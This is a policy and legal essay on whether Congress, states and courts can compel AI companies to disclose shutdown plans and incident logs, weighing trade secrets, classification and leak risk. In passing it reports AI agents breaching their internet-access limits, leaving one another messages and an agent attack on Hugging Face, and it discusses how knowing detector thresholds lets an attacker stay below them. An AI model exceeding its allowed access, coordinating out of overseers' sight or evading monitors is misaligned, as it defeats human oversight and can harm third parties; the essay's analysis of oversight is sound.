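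A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Parts of a shutdown plan could qualify, such as the design of the detectors OpenAI uses to inspect a model's internal activity. But trade-secret law mainly protects owners against theft and misuse, and gives them no general right to refuse a lawful demand. A judge, for example, can order a company to hand over trade secrets under restrictions.

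Congress has obtained trade secrets over a company's objections. In *Ashland Oil v. FTC* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington refused to stop the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from giving a House subcommittee Ashland's estimates of its natural gas reserves, which the company considered trade secrets. Two years later, in a similar case involving Exxon, the same court held that judges must presume committees will handle such information responsibly.

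In *Mazars*, the Supreme Court remarked that people who receive congressional subpoenas keep some traditional privileges, such as the one for communications with lawyers. That privilege could protect documents written after an incident, since companies often have lawyers direct their internal investigations. It would not cover a plan that engineers use to stop models, even if a lawyer had reviewed it.

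The weak point in Congress's position is protecting a trade secret after receiving it. Because of the immunity described earlier, a company can't sue a member who reveals the secret at a hearing, and the disclosure could destroy its value. Committees therefore often negotiate. In 2025, when Hawley demanded documents from technology companies about their chatbots, he invited any company that thought material was proprietary to discuss "an appropriate confidentiality agreement" with his staff (Office of Sen. Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). Such an agreement relies heavily on the committee's good faith, but it gives a company a better option than refusing outright.

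### How contempt works

If a company defies a subpoena, the committee can vote to recommend contempt, and the full House or Senate then decides whether to act. Congress has three ways to proceed:

| Route | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal contempt | The chamber refers the case to federal prosecutors; conviction can bring up to a year in jail and a fine | The Justice Department may decline to prosecute |
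| Civil enforcement | The chamber asks a judge to order compliance | Litigation and appeals take time |
| Inherent contempt | The chamber arrests and holds the person itself, as in *McGrain* | Congress has not used it since the 1930s |

The criminal fine is too small to worry a large AI company, but an executive might fear jail. Two former Trump advisers, Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, each served four months in 2024 for defying a House committee. Prosecution is much less likely if the administration sympathizes with the company. In 2027 a Democratic House would have to refer a case to President Trump's Justice Department, and Trump has urged Congress to hold back on regulating AI.

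That makes civil enforcement more promising. A 1978 law lets the Senate sue private parties to enforce its subpoenas. The House has no such law but can authorize a lawsuit itself. A judge who orders a company to comply can fine it for each day it refuses, which is a stronger incentive than a single criminal fine.

The Senate has gone to court to obtain documents about a company's internal procedures. In October 2015, Senate investigators subpoenaed Carl Ferrer, chief executive of the classified advertising website Backpage, for documents on how the company screened advertisements for sex trafficking. Ferrer refused to produce many of them, citing the First Amendment. The Senate voted 96–0 to go to court, and in August 2016 a federal judge ordered him to comply. An appeals court later vacated the ruling because the investigation had ended and the dispute was moot, so the ruling carries little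 weight as legal precedent.

Even with a unanimous Senate, getting the order took ten months. An AI company could replace several models in that time. Delay is also more useful against the House, whose subpoenas lapse at the end of each two-year Congress. But a shutdown plan and old logs would keep much of their value to Congress, and a company can decide to settle much earlier to avoid losing in court.

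### Why most members can only ask

Some committees require either the senior minority member's consent or a committee vote before the chair can issue a subpoena, but the majority party always has enough members to win that vote. A member of the minority can write letters and publicize the answers, but usually cannot force anyone to respond.

On the day the letters went to the companies, Casar, Ramirez and other House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, to schedule hearings at which AI chief executives would testify under oath. Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026) gives the text of their request. As the minority, the Democrats could do little on their own, and the request depended entirely on the Republicans' agreement.

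Minority members have slightly more power over the executive branch than over companies. A 1928 law lets any seven members of the House Oversight Committee request information from a federal agency without the chair's support, though courts have not settled whether members can enforce it. The law does not apply to companies, so Casar, who sits on that committee, could not have used it to get OpenAI's logs even with six colleagues. Section 1744, which gives senior minority members access to military orders, has no equivalent for AI companies either.

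The change of control in January 2027 matters more than any of these rules. Democratic committee chairs will be able to follow up their letters with subpoenas, while Republicans will need Democratic help to do the same. Hawley's investigation suggests that Republicans might sometimes get that help. But a chair also has to decide that a fight over a shutdown plan is worth the time, and Thompson's committee didn't choose to fight over the continuity annexes when it had the power in 2007.

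### The companies' objections

OpenAI and Anthropic have good reasons not to publish complete logs. Publication could expose the victims' private data and software flaws that other organizations have not fixed, and could show criminals how to repeat the attack. These risks justify removing passages or letting a few cleared staff read the logs under supervision, but they do not justify withholding facts such as how many times models crossed a boundary.

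Legal risk is another concern. On August 4, before Casar wrote to the companies, a group of State Attorneys General (2026) told OpenAI that it might have broken state and federal law and asked it to preserve its records. Such a company has to assume that anything it tells Congress could appear in a lawsuit, and knowingly making a false statement to a congressional investigation can be a crime. Lawyers would reasonably object to assuring Congress that the company had found every incident, but they could help it give a dated and qualified answer. Giving Congress a procedure that existed before the incident would not make that procedure more incriminating.

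Some of Casar's questions were also impractical to answer in two weeks. To count every unauthorized action by every internal model over a year, a company might have to search hundreds of millions of transcripts, and it would first have to decide what counts as unauthorized. Anthropic missed an incident because it searched quickly. A company could have given a provisional count, explained how it searched and promised an update, which would have told Congress more than not answering.

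Companies might also argue that they have volunteered more information than any law required, and that hostile demands will make the next company less candid. That is a real risk while disclosure remains voluntary. It is also a reason to give Congress or a regulator an enforceable right to the information, so that disclosure does not depend on how lawmakers treat the companies.

### State investigations and court discovery

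State officials issued subpoenas while Congress wrote letters. In August, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI for all documents related to the hack, due by September 14. He also wanted details of every employee involved in training the model and the names of anyone who had raised concerns beforehand, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Has to Answer to Alabama on Hugging Face Hack* (2026). On October 1, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced another subpoena as part of a wider investigation into the cybersecurity risks of OpenAI's models, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*.

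State attorneys general belong to the executive branch and mainly investigate violations of the law. State legislatures have their own investigative powers, which vary by state. Many can issue subpoenas, but they may struggle to enforce one against a company whose records and executives are elsewhere. In 2001 a California Senate committee voted to hold Enron, an energy company based in Texas, in contempt for withholding documents about California's electricity crisis. Enron went to court to challenge the committee's authority. California's legislature would have an easier time with OpenAI and Anthropic, since both are based in San Francisco, but it would still face objections if it sought information that federal law controls.

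Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* on October 15 that the FTC had also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over the safety incidents. Congress could get some of the documents through the FTC. The law protecting confidential material in the agency's files does not let it withhold that material from congressional committees, though it must notify the company when a committee asks. As with any formal committee request, minority members would probably need the majority's help.

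Lawsuits are another way to get this information, because in discovery each side can demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. To prove that, the state will want to know which warnings OpenAI received, what its procedures required and who decided to let the test continue, so the incident-response plan and the logs would be directly relevant.

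A private group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had already sued OpenAI in a California court on September 29. Liu reported that the group accuses OpenAI of violating the state's computer-access law and seeks an order barring the company's agents from accessing other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit." If the case goes forward, the group could seek many of the same documents, although its claim is narrower.

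Discovery in a lawsuit can get more information from a company than a letter from Congress can, and a judge can penalize a company that doesn't cooperate. But the documents go to the opposing lawyers, not to legislators, and judges routinely issue protective orders that restrict who may read trade secrets and security details. A legislator might see OpenAI's plan only if it became a public exhibit or a committee obtained it separately. Most civil cases settle before trial, and a settlement could leave the plan and the logs sealed in the lawyers' files.

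## When a company's plan becomes a government secret

A company that keeps its shutdown plan to itself can refuse to show it to a committee only on the company's own grounds. If officials classify the plan, the executive branch can refuse too, and the committee faces much the same dispute as in 2007. AI companies now share a good deal of information with security agencies, so officials could classify parts of a plan, though the classification rules make this harder than it sounds.

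### The ownership condition

The Obama administration's order sets four conditions for classifying information. An official with the proper authority must make the decision, the subject must fall into one of eight categories, and the official must expect disclosure to damage national security. The information must also be owned by the government, under its control, or produced by or for it. The order includes this last condition in its definition of "information," so even dangerous knowledge can't be classified under the order if it belongs entirely to a private company.

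Jimmy Carter's 1978 order explicitly said that officials could not classify private research that used no classified information until the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. Obama's order has no such sentence, but its general condition has much the same effect.

The answer for a shutdown plan therefore depends on why the company wrote it and who else holds it:

| Origin of the plan | Can officials classify it? |
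|---|---|
| Written for the company's own use | No |
| Written under a defense contract | Yes, if it meets the other conditions |
| Written for the company's own use, then filed with an agency | Doubtful, though they can classify the agency's own analysis of it |

Suppose the Pentagon hires a company to run a model on a military network and to write a procedure for cutting the model off. The company produces that procedure for the government, and the procedure could fall into the classification category for military plans or the one for vulnerabilities of systems related to national security. A contractor that thinks its work needs classifying must protect it and send it promptly to the agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

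That doesn't have to make the whole plan secret. Officials must mark which portions of a document are classified and, if only a small part is, put it in a separate addendum where practical. Bush's directive similarly had a public text and secret annexes. A contractor could keep its general shutdown procedure unclassified and put the military details in a classified annex. Officials also may not classify information to restrain competition, so they couldn't classify a plan to protect a company from its rivals.

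It is harder to say whether the government controls a plan that a company has filed with an agency, because Obama's order does not define "control." Earlier orders defined it as the authority of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it. Under that definition, an agency does not control a company's plan merely by holding a copy. A government lawyer could argue that an agency controls any document it holds, but even that argument gives the government no obvious control over the original in the company's files.

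A plan for a model could also stay secret long after anyone needed to protect it. Officials normally classify a document for 10 years if they can't set an earlier date for declassifying it, and they can choose up to 25 years. The company might retire the model within a year.

### Inventions and nuclear secrets

Two older laws can restrict information that a private owner created. The Invention Secrecy Act lets the patent office impose secrecy on a purely private invention if publishing it might harm national security. The act also covers inventions in which the government has an ownership interest, which is how the Congressional Research Service describes it. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy on a voice scrambler designed by a group of inventors in Seattle, then lifted the order months later after bad publicity.

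The act applies to patent applications, so it could cover a new detector for inspecting a model's internal activity if the company tried to patent it, but not a shutdown procedure the company keeps as a trade secret.

The Atomic Energy Act restricts data about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material, regardless of who owns the data. The government has long argued that such data is secret from the moment anyone creates it. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author said he had pieced together from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so the appeals court never ruled on the argument.

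A shutdown plan would rarely contain nuclear data, though incident logs might if a model had worked out part of a weapon's design during a test. Such data is subject to unusually strict secrecy, but the act also explicitly requires the Energy Department to keep the congressional committees that oversee it "fully and currently informed" about its activities.

### Protected critical infrastructure information

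In 2002 Congress created a milder protection for companies that tell the government about weaknesses in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and telephone networks. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6* (2024), a company must submit the information voluntarily and state in writing that it expects protection. The information must go to the Department of Homeland Security, so a plan sent only to the National Security Agency (NSA) would not be protected.

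After accepting the information, the department cannot release it under the Freedom of Information Act. If the company submitted it in good faith, no government authority may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. A federal employee who knowingly discloses it without authorization faces up to a year in prison and loses their job. The company also keeps any trade-secret protection it had.

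Whether a shutdown plan qualifies depends on what the model does and whether the law requires the company to file the plan. A plan for cutting off a model that helps run a power grid is much more likely to qualify than a plan for a research prototype. Under the U.S. Code, a submission is not voluntary if the agency used its legal authority to compel it, and neither are statements that a company submits during regulatory proceedings. Sending a plan voluntarily also does not excuse a company from a separate duty to file one.

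The law has included explicit exceptions for Congress since it was drafted in 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officials may disclose protected information to either chamber, or to a committee or subcommittee on matters within its jurisdiction. They may also disclose it to the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, for the agency's work.

An agency therefore cannot cite this law as its reason for refusing a committee's request. But the exceptions permit disclosure without requiring it, so a committee might still need a subpoena. They also don't mention individual members, so they would not have covered DeFazio's first request, which he made alone, or Casar's letters to the AI companies.

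The exception for GAO may be the more useful of the two. GAO's auditors could review any company plans the department holds, as they did with agencies' plans, and tell members of Congress whether they were adequate.

The statute also does not block other ways of getting the same information. Santa Clara County had submitted its digital map data to the department and then refused to release it under California's public records law. In 2009 a state appeals court held that the federal protection restricts those who receive information from the department, not those who submit it. That ruling does not bind Congress or the federal courts, but under the same reasoning a company would not be able to shield its plan from disclosure by submitting a copy to the department.

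### The classified briefings of April 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have already shown that a committee can hear company secrets in a classified setting. In April 2026 they gave two separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. The subjects included the hacking abilities of their new models, the risks to critical infrastructure, and a White House memo accusing China of copying American models. OpenAI said it had briefed several other House and Senate committees the same week.

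A company's own information does not become classified just because its executives describe it in a secure room. The briefings may have been classified because they drew on government intelligence, such as the evidence about China, but the public accounts don't give the reason or mention any discussion of shutdown plans.

On May 13 Anthropic demonstrated its Mythos model live to the committee's members. The briefing was closed but not classified, and CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos* reported that the committee's Democrats were asking for a classified one. Bennie Thompson, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the three members most responsible for following up, could not attend. Attendees described the session to reporters within hours, though nothing they revealed seems harmful.

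Some members heard about the model from the government instead. General Joshua Rudd, who runs the NSA, briefed the two leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee on Mythos, according to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*. Senators who learn about a company's model this way depend on what an agency chooses to tell them, and they may not be able to repeat it to colleagues.

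### The June 2026 export directive

In June 2026 the government issued an export-control directive against Anthropic's models, and lawmakers demanded the rationale. Although Anthropic owns the models, officials can classify their reasons for restricting them, and the company could not reveal any reasons it never received.

Export law gives Congress unusually broad access to information the government collects from companies. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires agencies to give information obtained under it to a committee with jurisdiction if the chair or the senior minority member asks. The committee may disclose that information only if the full committee decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. If a company filed part of a shutdown plan with an export license application, even the senior minority member could probably get that part. The act less clearly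 gives Congress a right to see the government's internal reasoning, which is what the lawmakers wanted.

### The December 2026 cryptography findings

PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports that on December 2, the NSA said leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, but withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

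Neither the companies nor the government has identified the affected standards, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. Johnson blamed the missing details for a week of dire speculation online, including fears that banks were days from becoming vulnerable.

Quite a few people outside the two companies knew more. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) traced the private conversations with the administration back to the summer. The companies had informed the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests AI models. Other technology companies received private briefings before endorsing the NSA's warning. Political Wire's *Eight Tech Giants Make Urgent AI Encryption Warning* (2026) quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company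 Cloudflare: "Yes, we were briefed on something." The US government also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, according to The Record.

None of these accounts mentions anyone telling Congress, so there is no public evidence that a committee learned of the weaknesses in the several months before the NSA's announcement. A secret briefing of the intelligence committees is quite possible, since the law requires agencies to keep them informed of intelligence activities. But an AI company's discovery about mathematics is not obviously an intelligence activity, so that requirement may not have applied.

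The findings also show how a secret can be under joint control without being classified. Their subject is eligible for classification because cryptology is one of the order's eight categories. But the companies made the discoveries with their own models, and consulting the government about disclosure does not give it ownership or, on the narrower reading, control. If the government has no contract or other claim to the findings, a committee could demand them from the companies, which could object that disclosure is risky but could not cite classification. The NSA's own analysis could be classified because the government produced it.

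VandeHei also reported that the administration had asked the companies to pause this research and had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models in what resembled "a secret regulatory regime." *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA disputes the reported request to pause. If officials have held back models, they have made decisions much like those in a shutdown plan, and the government would own the records.

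### The government's own plan for an AI emergency

Unlike a company's shutdown plan, a federal plan would have to settle which official can demand a shutdown, under what law, and how agencies would keep working without models they rely on. The 2007 refusal applies most directly to such a plan. A president could classify the plan, claim executive privilege over some of the advice behind it, and dispute a committee's need to know. If the plan covered a catastrophe that threatened the government's essential functions, it would be part of continuity of government.

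No federal plan devoted to an AI emergency seems to be public. The government has published a general plan for major cyberattacks that assigns agencies to lead the response, and the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan recommended adding AI to the federal playbooks for cyber incidents. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that a June 2026 presidential memorandum directs agencies to guard the most capable models and their data centers against foreign adversaries. These protections against theft or attack leave open what the government would do if the model itself were the danger.

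The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump announced on October 4 and put under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is the most likely to write a fuller plan. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that it had formally adopted its charter by mid-October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that it started with a 120-day clock and told AI companies to report incidents. If the 120 days began when the task force started work, they end in February 2027, soon after Democrats take control of Congress.

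Trump said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Fortune's list does not include Congress. Days earlier, six AI companies had signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Companies that report incidents to a task force under Clayton will be reporting to officials who routinely classify information.

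A federal plan could also include parts of a company's plan, such as the names of employees who can shut down a model. The government could classify the combined plan as its own document. The government can also classify a compilation of unclassified facts if combining them reveals something new and damaging. The company would still own its original list of names.

### Whether sharing a plan hides it from Congress

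The danger is greatest for material written under a government contract. Officials would decide whether a committee had a need to know what was in a classified annex. A contractor who handed over the annex without permission could lose access to classified information. Trump's November 2026 order on contractors adds another obstacle. The Justice Department could also sue to stop a willing company from complying, as it did in the AT&T case.

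Some might welcome classification as the safest way for members to read a plan. Congress already has secure rooms, oaths and cleared committee staff, and leakers who lack a member's immunity could be prosecuted. The April briefings suggest that companies are comfortable with these arrangements. A company worried about sabotage might reasonably prefer them to a confidentiality agreement that depends on a committee's good faith.

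But the same precautions were available in 2007, and the White House still refused. A committee can keep an unclassified trade secret in a locked room and restrict who reads it, without giving officials a veto. Classification also makes it harder for members to explain in a public debate why a company's plan is inadequate. Classification makes sense for the few pages that would help an attacker and that the government can legally classify.

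When a company writes a plan for itself, filing a copy with an agency should not stop a committee from demanding the original. In practice, the company may refer the committee to the agency, and the agency may reply that the plan belongs to the company. The committee can test these answers by asking exactly what officials have classified. The order requires a classified document to be marked with who classified it and a concise reason that cites at least one of the eight categories, unless those details would themselves reveal a secret.

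## Whether the reasons for secrecy apply to a company

A company that wrote its shutdown plan for its own use can't rely on classification, so it has to justify secrecy by the harm disclosure would do. The White House offered no such justification in 2007, but a full defense of its refusal would rest on five reasons: an enemy could exploit the plan, more readers mean more leaks, planners need to speak frankly, the branches of government are separate, and the president commands the armed forces. A company can also cite trade secrets, the risk of lawsuits and harm to its reputation.

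| Reason for secrecy | Does it apply to a company? | What it can protect |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy could exploit the plan | Yes | Credentials, the names of people who hold them, detector settings, unfixed gaps |
| More readers mean more leaks | Yes, but often weakly | The same details |
| Planners need candor | Partly | Drafts and frank discussion after an incident |
| The branches are separate | No | Nothing |
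| The president commands the armed forces | No | Nothing, unless the government asserts its own interest |
| Trade secrets | Partly | The design of detectors and shutdown tools |
| Legal liability | Partly | Lawyers' advice |
| Reputation | No | Nothing |

### Deep and shallow secrets

Some of these reasons justify hiding what a plan contains, but very few justify hiding that it exists. In *Deep Secrecy*, a law review article on government secrets, Pozen (2010) calls a secret shallow if ordinary citizens know that officials are withholding something and can partly guess what it is. A secret is deep if a small group of similar officials hides its existence, so nobody else can question how they use it. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele introduced the distinction in 1988 for disputes between private parties, so it applies to companies as well as governments.

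Most secrets fall between the extremes. Pozen places them by how many people know, how varied those people are, how much they know and how early they learn it.

The continuity annexes were a shallow secret because Bush's public directive mentioned them, which is how DeFazio knew what to ask for. The relocation of officials after September 11 was a much deeper secret until a newspaper revealed it. OpenAI's incident-response plan is a shallow secret like the annexes, since the company has named the plan and published a summary.

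Incidents can be deeper secrets than the plan. Casar could ask about OpenAI's escalation rules because people expect any large company to have some. But outsiders had no reason to ask about the agents' first breach of their internet limits, in May 2026, until the company disclosed it that summer. A committee that receives only a plan will not learn of an incident the company handled quietly.

Shallow secrecy can still do harm. Jenny-Brooke Condon, a law professor at Seton Hall University, argues that scholars have paid too little attention to shallow secrets that conceal illegal government conduct. A committee that knows a plan exists can ask for it, but someone outside the company still has to read the plan to find out whether it is lawful or any good.

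### What an attacker could use

Cryptographers have a well-tested way of deciding what to hide. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2004) explains in *The Non-Security of Secrecy* that a key is short and easy to change, so its owner can recover from losing it, whereas a system that depends on hiding its whole design cannot recover once the design gets out.

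Much of a shutdown plan is design in this sense. The design covers how serious an incident must be, which team may order a stop and how long staff have to decide. The passwords that cut off a model are the keys, and the company can replace a leaked one within minutes. A plan that would fail if an outsider learned which executive can order a shutdown is too fragile. OpenAI published its 30-minute rule, so it presumably thought the rule would work even if attackers knew about it.

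Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't fit every emergency plan, however. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may well stop the first trespasser, but it works much less well against the next one, who has seen or heard where it is. Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counselor for privacy, observes that hackers can attack firewalls, encryption and commercial software again and again. Hiding the design of such systems gains little because attackers learn it anyway, and the owners can use each attack to improve their defenses.

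A plan for surviving a nuclear attack is more like the pit, because the enemy may attack only once and no outside expert can test the plan under real conditions and report its flaws. Its secrets are also expensive to replace. The principle therefore does not hold for the location of a hardened shelter.

Even that secrecy may be less justified than it seems. FAS (2002) found the justification for keeping the two main relocation sites out of the Washington Post "not entirely clear" and asked how many such facilities lay within a helicopter ride of Washington. If there are only a few, an enemy could watch all of them.

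A shutdown plan is partly like a cipher and partly like an emergency shelter. As with a cipher, AI companies can learn from repeated incidents. But Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if everything except its key is public, still fails for three parts of the plan.

Detector settings are one thing a company has reason to keep secret. Someone who knows exactly what sets off an alarm can stay just below that level, and the company may have to redesign the detector to recover. Swire contrasts the pit with a hidden camera, which can record one trespasser after another without being noticed. A detector that silently alerts staff is like the camera, so its settings can stay secret through many attacks. Anthropic's detector blocks an action and ends the task, which is safer in the moment but lets whoever is testing it learn roughly where the limit is. Attackers can also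 share what they learn, much as OpenAI's agents left one another messages.

A company also has reason to keep secret the names of the people who can stop a model. An attacker could bribe, threaten or impersonate them, and a company can't replace an experienced engineer as quickly as it can change a password. These employees have their own interest in privacy and safety, whatever the company wants.

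The third is any gap in monitoring that the company has not yet fixed. Once it fixes the gap, the reason for secrecy largely disappears.

Purdue University's information security research center, CERIAS, defends a wider use of secrecy. It argues that obscurity makes an attacker work harder and may force the attacker to probe the system, which gives the defender a chance to notice. That is a fair reason to keep a full plan off the internet even if no single page is dangerous. A company could add that harmless details can be revealing when an enemy combines them. Pozen accepts this but points out that an official could use the same argument to withhold almost anything.

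None of this shows that a committee should be kept from reading the plan. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) judges a disclosure by how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Publishing a password helps only attackers, but letting a committee's technical staff read the rules for restarting a model gives attackers very little and could prevent a repeat of OpenAI's restart on July 7.

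Evidence also suggests that the size of the audience matters. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared software flaws that researchers disclosed to everyone with flaws they disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure led to attacks that started sooner, spread faster and reached more targets. A software flaw is more directly useful to an attacker than most of a shutdown plan, so the effect would probably be smaller for a plan. The result supports the companies' refusal of Casar's request to publish their logs, but it doesn't support telling nobody, because limited disclosure, the safer method in the study, still involves telling someone.

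### How much risk extra readers add

A company can accept all this and still object that a committee might leak the plan. A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much extra readers could affect that risk.

Suppose each reader has a probability *p* of leaking the plan in any one year. The chance that one reader keeps the secret for a year is 1 − *p*. If readers act independently, the chance that all *n* of them keep it for *t* years is (1 − *p*) raised to the power *nt*. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

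1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*)

With *p* at 0.1 percent and *t* at two years, the results are:

| Who has read the plan | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 8 readers | 1.6% |
| 60 readers | 11.3% |
| 300 employees | 45.1% |
| 300 employees and 8 others | 46.0% |
| 300 employees and 60 others | 51.3% |

Eight readers could be a group like the Gang of Eight, and 60 could be a committee with some of its staff. If nobody else knew the plan, sharing it with 60 people would create an 11.3 percent risk of a leak. But the people who carry out a plan have to be able to read it. If 300 employees already know it, the 60 new readers add only 6.2 percentage points to the risk, because in many of the cases where one of them leaks the plan, an employee would have leaked it too. This also weakens the White House's case for secrecy, since officials in many agencies needed to know at least their own parts of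 the continuity plan.

Whether the added risk is worth taking depends on what the readers might contribute. If a leak and an undiscovered fault would do equal harm, sharing the plan with 60 readers is worthwhile if they have more than a 6.2 percent chance of finding a fault that the company missed and getting it fixed. If a leak would do ten times as much harm as the fault, the required chance is about 62 percent for 60 readers and about 9 percent for eight.

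GAO's audits suggest that outside readers of a plan often find faults. In GAO's first review, none of the agencies whose plans it examined could document that they had followed all the guidance. However, many of those faults may have been minor, and finding a fault does little good if the company ignores it. Leaving passwords and names out of the copy given to outside readers would reduce the damage from a leak.

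The yearly leak rate is the least certain number. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) used a similar formula and estimated the rate from three secrets that insiders exposed: the National Security Agency's mass surveillance of the internet, the Tuskegee syphilis experiment and faulty forensic work at the FBI. The highest estimate, from the FBI case, was about 0.0245 percent per person per year, roughly a quarter of the rate in the example. At that rate, adding 60 readers to 300 employees would raise the two-year risk of a leak from 13.7 to 16.2 percent.

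These estimates can't settle the matter. Grimes deliberately used high headcounts, such as the NSA's entire staff, which makes each person look more discreet. But he used only secrets that came out, which makes leaks look more common. All three cases also involved wrongdoing or incompetence that harmed people, which gives insiders a much stronger moral reason to talk than a competent shutdown plan would.

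The assumption that readers leak independently is also doubtful, since a bitter hearing might tempt several members to leak at once. If leaks cluster while the average rate stays the same, the chance of at least one leak is lower than the formula gives, but when one member leaks, others are more likely to leak too.

New readers can also change how existing readers behave. Pozen argues that a very deep secret may be more likely to leak, because an unhappy insider has nobody else to tell. He cites Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who called The New York Times about the Bush administration's secret surveillance program. If worried employees could take complaints to a committee, and their yearly leak rate fell from 0.1 to 0.08 percent, the drop would offset the risk from the 60 new readers.

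Members of Congress might be much less discreet than employees. If the 60 new readers leaked at five times the employees' rate, the total risk of a leak would rise to 69.9 percent. This is a serious possibility, since people who attended Anthropic's closed demonstration in May 2026 described it to reporters within hours. But that was a product demonstration, and members may be more careful with a list of credentials.

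The calculation favors a few well-chosen readers over a whole committee. Pozen also argues, on different grounds, that the group that knows a secret needs to be diverse but not always large. Three hundred employees share an employer and may share its blind spots. A few government auditors would bring a different view and, in the example, raise the risk by less than one percentage point.

### Candor

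Officials often say they can't plan frankly if outsiders will read what they write. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court accepted that people who expect publicity "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances." This concern is a large part of the case for executive privilege, but it applies in much the same way to any company. An engineer might not admit to dismissing an alarm if a senator could read the admission aloud.

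The concern is mainly a reason to protect discussion, such as early drafts, arguments over where to set a limit and interviews after an incident. It hardly applies to a shutdown plan in force, which is an instruction, as the continuity annexes were. Hawley's demand for internal communications was the most open to this objection of the requests in 2026. The objection would barely apply to a request for the plan alone.

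The Court also doubted that Nixon's advisers would become less frank because of "infrequent occasions of disclosure" in criminal cases. A company could respond that Congress might ask after every incident, which would make disclosure routine. That would be a good reason to limit how often a committee reads internal messages, but the company could still show the committee its current plan.

The need for candor is also no reason to hide that a discussion took place. Pozen points out that the Supreme Court's justices still seem able to reason together even though everyone knows they discuss cases in private. An AI company could tell a committee that its leaders met on a certain date to decide whether to stop a test, without handing over a transcript.

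### Why the constitutional reasons do not transfer

In *Nixon*, the Court traced the president's privilege to the supremacy of each branch "within its own assigned area of constitutional duties." A president can therefore resist a committee partly because Congress is not the president's superior. Congress could by law require every AI company to have a shutdown plan and specify what the plan must contain, but it does not have the same power over how a president takes advice.

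A company has constitutional rights, such as protection against unreasonable searches. These rights can restrict how Congress or an agency obtains a document, but they do not make the company a branch of government. The duty of accommodation from the *AT&T* case also does not apply to companies, so a committee that negotiates with one does so for practical reasons.

A company that used the argument from separate branches would be relying on one that is contested even for presidents. Heidi Kitrosser, a law professor, argues in *Secrecy and Separated Powers* (2007) that the Constitution is best read as disfavoring claims of executive privilege against Congress.

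The argument from military command fails for a similar reason. In *Egan*, the Supreme Court linked the president's control of national security information to the role of commander in chief. An AI company may build systems that the armed forces use, but it commands no troops and has no constitutional duty to defend the country.

The country's security may still depend on a company's models, as the company might reply, but the government has to make that claim. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court held that the privilege to withhold military and state secrets in court belongs to the government and "can neither be claimed nor waived by a private party." If officials think disclosing a page of a company's plan would endanger the armed forces, they can tell the committee. If they have not objected, the company's own appeal to national security is much less convincing.

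*Reynolds* also shows that keeping an incident report secret can hide mistakes. After a military plane crashed in 1948 while testing secret electronic equipment, the widows of three civilians aboard sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, saying that disclosure would endanger national security, and the Court accepted this without reading the report. When the report became public about half a century later, it described maintenance failures and revealed little about the equipment. The Air Force may still have sincerely feared disclosing something sensitive.

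### Trade secrets, lawsuits and reputation

Companies also want secrecy to beat rivals, a motive that governments mostly lack. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (Swire, 2006) distinguishes this competitive motive from the security motive of stopping attackers. An organization can have both motives for keeping the same document secret, which makes it easy to present a commercial preference as a safety measure.

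One way to separate security secrets from commercial ones is to ask whether the company would still hide a page if it had no competitors. It would still hide its credentials, which are a security secret, but it might well reveal how it made its detectors cheap to run, which is mainly a commercial secret. Disclosing a deadline for pausing a model would give a rival almost no advantage, and the public would benefit if rivals copied a good one.

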